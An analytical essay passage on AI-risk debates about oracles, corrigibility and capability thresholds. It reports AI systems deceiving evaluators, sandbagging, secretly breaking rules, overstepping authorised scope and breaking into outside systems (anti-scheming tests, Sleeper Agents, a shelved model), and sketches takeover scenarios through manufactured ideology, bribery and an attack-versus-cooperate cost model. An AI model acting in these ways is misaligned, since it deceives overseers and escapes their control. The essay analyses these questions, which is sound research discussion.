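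People can now consult a kind of oracle about right and wrong. In an earlier comment, Barnett argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, used to expect difficulty both in writing down a function that tells good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person can, and in making an AI care about it. He thinks GPT-4 comes close to overcoming the first difficulty, since anyone can describe a situation to it and get a sensible judgement back.

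Barnett's opponents replied that this works only for familiar situations. They doubted that GPT-4 would give good answers about what sort of world a superintelligence should build. A specification that left out only our dislike of boredom, for example, could produce a single pleasant experience repeated forever. Barnett thought that this objection changed the question, because hardly any human could say what sort of world to build either. He added that an AI that followed common-sense morality would see that it shouldn't do anything drastic and irreversible before consulting people. Good moral advice shows what an oracle knows, but an expert on ethics may still cheat, and both sides agreed that the advice didn't settle what the oracle would do if it could act.

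Barnett expected models trained with 10 to 1,000 times as much computing power to become much more agentic and to stay roughly as *corrigible*, meaning that they would still let people correct them and turn them off. Kokotajlo expected little trouble while models were worse than people at what he called agency skills, the ability to work towards ambitious goals in varied and difficult settings over long periods. He feared severe trouble once they became good at it, when it might be too late to do much. Barnett asked how sharp the change would be, and Kokotajlo had no ready answer. He also suspected that their forecasts wouldn't differ until after the point of no return, too late to compare them.

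Barnett also complained that whenever somebody builds a useful AI that accepts correction, a pessimist can say it isn't the type people were worried about. He argued that if such systems can compete with the worrying type, nobody needs to build it. His opponent answered that companies were about to make their models far more agentic, and probably couldn't keep them open to correction by present methods. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had the same disagreement in 2012, when Karnofsky described a safer design and Yudkowsky doubted that people would stick to it.

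### Where present systems fall on the old scale

The 2012 oracle paper drew its line at human-equivalent intelligence, the level $h$ in the inequality $c^* \ge h$. Chalmers had admitted that treating intelligence as one quantity was a simplification. That simplification mattered little while machines were worse than people at nearly everything the debate was about. But an assistant that beats experts at some tasks and fails at others is not clearly above or below $h$.

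*The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the case for expecting catastrophe, advises readers not to think in terms of "human-level" AI. Weak AIs should show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", and strong ones should fall well outside the human range. Even in a single skill, machines may stay at the human level only briefly. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, went from knowing nothing about the game to far surpassing every human player in three days.

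Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that "less capable systems" were unlikely to pose much of a threat, but which systems this covers depends on what "less capable" means. If it means worse than people at everything, the claim applies to almost nothing, because even a pocket calculator is better than people at arithmetic. If it means worse than people at something important, the claim applies to every assistant now in use, including those that are far better than people at other important things.

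The clause in the 2012 paper could mean worse than humans on average, but an average depends on the weights. Suppose an ordinary expert scores 100 at each of four skills, and an assistant scores 150 at persuasion, 140 at chemistry, 60 at noticing its own mistakes and 30 at running a long project. With equal weights the assistant averages 95, just below human level. Someone who counts long projects twice gets 82, while someone who counts persuasion twice gets 106 and concludes that the clause never applied to the assistant. The paper gives no basis for choosing between these weightings.

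The problem also affects the texts that warn of danger. MIRI defines a superintelligence as an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. A system that substantially surpassed humans in science but not in business wouldn't count, though it might still be able to design a pathogen. Arbital's rule of naming the ability behind each danger avoids these difficulties. For an oracle, the obvious ability is persuasion, since an oracle can affect the world only through people who listen to it.

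### Persuasion and the 2012 reassurance

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result is more telling because donors had to give something up, not just agree with an argument.

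Persuasion doesn't require access to machinery or bank accounts, so this evidence applies to systems that only talk. It also undermines the most likely reason for the reassuring clause, that people could outwit a machine less capable than themselves. They may be unable to outwit one that is trying to persuade them, even if it is worse than they are at many other things.

A program can also hold far more conversations than a canvasser, which multiplies its advantage, as scale did with the begging letters. Fraudsters and political parties would both find that useful. If "much of a threat" covers such harms, the clause looks wrong about present systems. These harms don't refute the clause if it refers to a threat to the future of humanity, as the paper's abstract suggests.

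The experiment doesn't show that an AI will try to persuade people for its own purposes, since the researchers gave it the task. It also isn't a test of Yudkowsky's box, because his gatekeepers had decided beforehand to refuse, while a passer-by who gives a canvasser £5 usually hasn't made any decision in advance. But the comparison with professionals measured the AI's advantage over skilled people, which the box games did not do.

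How persuasion might lead to greater danger came up in another argument between Barnett and Kokotajlo. Barnett worries less than many people about a violent takeover because taking over the world has costs, and an AI that could succeed might still do better by compromise. This adds a term to the earlier model of when an AI would strike. Let $k$ be the cost of the attack itself. Even if the AI is certain to win, it attacks only when

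$$W - k > C.$$

If winning is worth 100 to an AI, cooperating is worth 60, and attacking uses up 45, then attacking leaves it with 55 and it prefers to cooperate. On this view, even a very powerful AI is dangerous only if it gains more by attacking than by cooperating.

Kokotajlo objected that a takeover needn't be violent or illegal. In one of his examples, AIs invent an ideology "as virulent as communism and christianity combined", and people come to worship the AIs and willingly starve to feed a growing robot economy. In another, they bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution and then build factories across the ocean floor until the seas boil. Such methods would make $k$ small. The ideology example is the relevant one for oracles, because a system confined to answering questions can offer only ideas. Both examples are extreme, as Kokotajlo said. Someone who gives a few pounds when asked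 may refuse to give a few hundred, and voluntary starvation is a far greater sacrifice. The donation experiment makes his first step easier to believe but is little evidence for the rest.

### Conduct under test

In Bostrom's story the AI behaves better each time its makers improve it, until it turns on them. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, studied some recent models that had a reason to misbehave. They looked for *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They used 26 kinds of evaluation, with more than 180 settings, that were unlike the training they were studying. OpenAI's model o3 took covert actions in 13 per cent of cases. After the researchers applied deliberative alignment, which teaches a model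 to reason about a written set of principles before it acts, the rate dropped to 0.4 per cent.

The first figure counts against any simple rule that smarter models behave better, because o3 was much more capable than GPT-4. The researchers chose situations that would tempt o3, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it deceives ordinary users. Some of the settings gave the model tools, but an oracle could also deliberately do badly on a test, since that requires only answers.

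The second figure is encouraging and hard to interpret. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably in a test of their alignment, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. They therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models that had recognised the test. Suppose a model recognises a fraction $r$ of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, and otherwise acts covertly at a rate $c$. The researchers would observe

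$$R = (1-r)\,c.$$

With $R$ at 0.4 per cent, a model that recognised half the tests would have a true rate of 0.8 per cent when it thought nobody was testing it. If it recognised nine in ten, the true rate would be 4 per cent. These values of $r$ are only illustrations, but a laboratory can't calculate $c$ from $R$ without knowing $r$.

In reply to Barnett, one commenter argued that models of the GPT-4 generation had no meaningful awareness of their situation. The commenter cited *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic experiment in which models reasoned about deceiving their trainers on a scratchpad the trainers had provided. A model that really understood its position, the commenter thought, wouldn't write such things there. The models of 2025 still wrote down their suspicions, so by that standard they didn't fully understand their situation, but their suspicions did change what they did. They seem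 to have had the kind of partial awareness that Yudkowsky thought might come before any skill at using it.

In 2026 several agents that companies were testing broke into outside organisations' computer systems, but those agents had tools and network access and weren't question-answerers.

GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to Bostrom's subject, the behaviour of a stronger model in tests before release. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's release, planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. OpenAI had already released an earlier Astra model to customers that month, so the newer version's failure doesn't fit a pattern in which models do better in tests with each improvement. But OpenAI may have become stricter after the summer's incidents, in which case the newer model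 could have failed without being worse than the older one.

The result fits neither side of the forum argument well. Barnett had expected obedience to hold steady as models became more agentic, but here a developer couldn't rely on it. A patient schemer of the kind Bostrom described, however, would have taken care to pass. A model that oversteps its limits in front of its testers either isn't hiding anything or hides it badly, and Goertzel would have recognised the second possibility. A model may overstep openly, without scheming, because it is trying too hard to finish the job.

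Another forum contributor had predicted that early powerful models would scheme fairly obviously and not very well, and that developers would release them anyway through irresponsibility or competitive pressure. Barnett asked whether, given that prediction, it would be surprising to see no obvious scheming within one to five years. In this case the developer found that the model behaved badly and held it back, so the prediction about release failed.

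### How defenders now restate the threshold

MIRI still argues for a threshold. Its 2025 introduction is about superintelligence, and MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments don't respond aggressively in the near future. The introduction also argues that many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence don't naturally appear at "lower, passively safe levels of capability". Like the 2012 paper, it sets a lower bound on the start of danger, but it doesn't specify where passive safety ends.

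Unlike the 2012 clause, it comes with reasons. An AI that pursues a goal will treat people who interfere as obstacles. This "may only be a nuisance" while the AI is less intelligent than people, but becomes an enormous problem once it is more intelligent. Many goals are also safe only because the system pursuing them is weak. MIRI compares the aims that training produces to the human taste for sweet and fatty food, which led people to a good diet until they could invent junk food. If an assistant has learned to seek approval instead of the user's benefit, seeking approval may benefit the user for years, then stop doing so once the assistant can get approval in ways that nobody foresaw. This is the same problem as the sponsor-pleaser, and good behaviour in weak systems isn't evidence against it.

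MIRI also replies to Barnett that obedience and incompetence may have the same cause. People remark that ChatGPT doesn't seem to pursue goals, and that it is bad at very long tasks such as writing a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. MIRI thinks these are the same observation. It argues that to finish a long project, a system has to notice obstacles, adapt and keep going, and that a system that does this reliably is pursuing a goal in the only sense that matters. The chess program Stockfish does this on a board, though it has no human feelings. MIRI saw an early sign of this in OpenAI's o1, which planned further ahead and was more tenacious than earlier language models.

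If that is right, limiting a system to answering questions offers less protection than it seems to. A user who asks for a cure for a rare disease wants only an answer, but to find it the system might have to work for months, dropping failed approaches and looking for more data or computing time, with the same persistence as an agent. Barnett can reply that persisting at a task a user has set, and then stopping, is what he means by doing what we want. Drexler made a similar point about his translator. The disagreement is over whether training can produce this persistence without it spreading beyond the task. Assistants can't yet work for months on one question, so their behavior doesn't settle it.

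MIRI also draws a lesson from clumsy deceivers, nearly the opposite of Goertzel's. In *Sleeper Agents*, a model with secret instructions hid them during evaluations and calculated when to lie so that its evaluators would release it, though it did this badly. MIRI expects the first systems that cross any dangerous threshold to be bad at their new skill, and fears that observers will conclude too early that the behaviour is harmless. It adds that developers who reject models for dangerous-looking thoughts may end up with models that hide such thoughts. Some of the fall from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent could in principle reflect such hiding, so the researchers' finding about test awareness matters more than the size of the fall.

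MIRI advises readers to stop thinking about human-level AI, yet it distinguishes a nuisance from an enormous problem by whether the AI is less or more intelligent than people. An assistant with some subhuman and some superhuman skills fits neither category.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, draw a different line in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They separate the time before an AI could kill everyone and resist correction from the time after, when it must never try because it would succeed. The methods have to work in the second period but can be tested and repaired only in the first. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can examine as often as they like on the ground but can't reach after launch, when it meets conditions that the ground tests didn't reproduce.

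This version depends on what an AI could do against the people around it, as Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage did, rather than on reaching a human-equivalent level. A system with uneven abilities could therefore cross the line through one or two exceptional skills. Present assistants fall before the line almost by definition, because their makers can still retrain them and switch them off. Barnett's evidence therefore doesn't refute the view, but test scores can't show how far away the line is either. OpenAI could decide not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which puts that model before the line. A developer would learn that it had crossed the line only when such a decision no longer worked.
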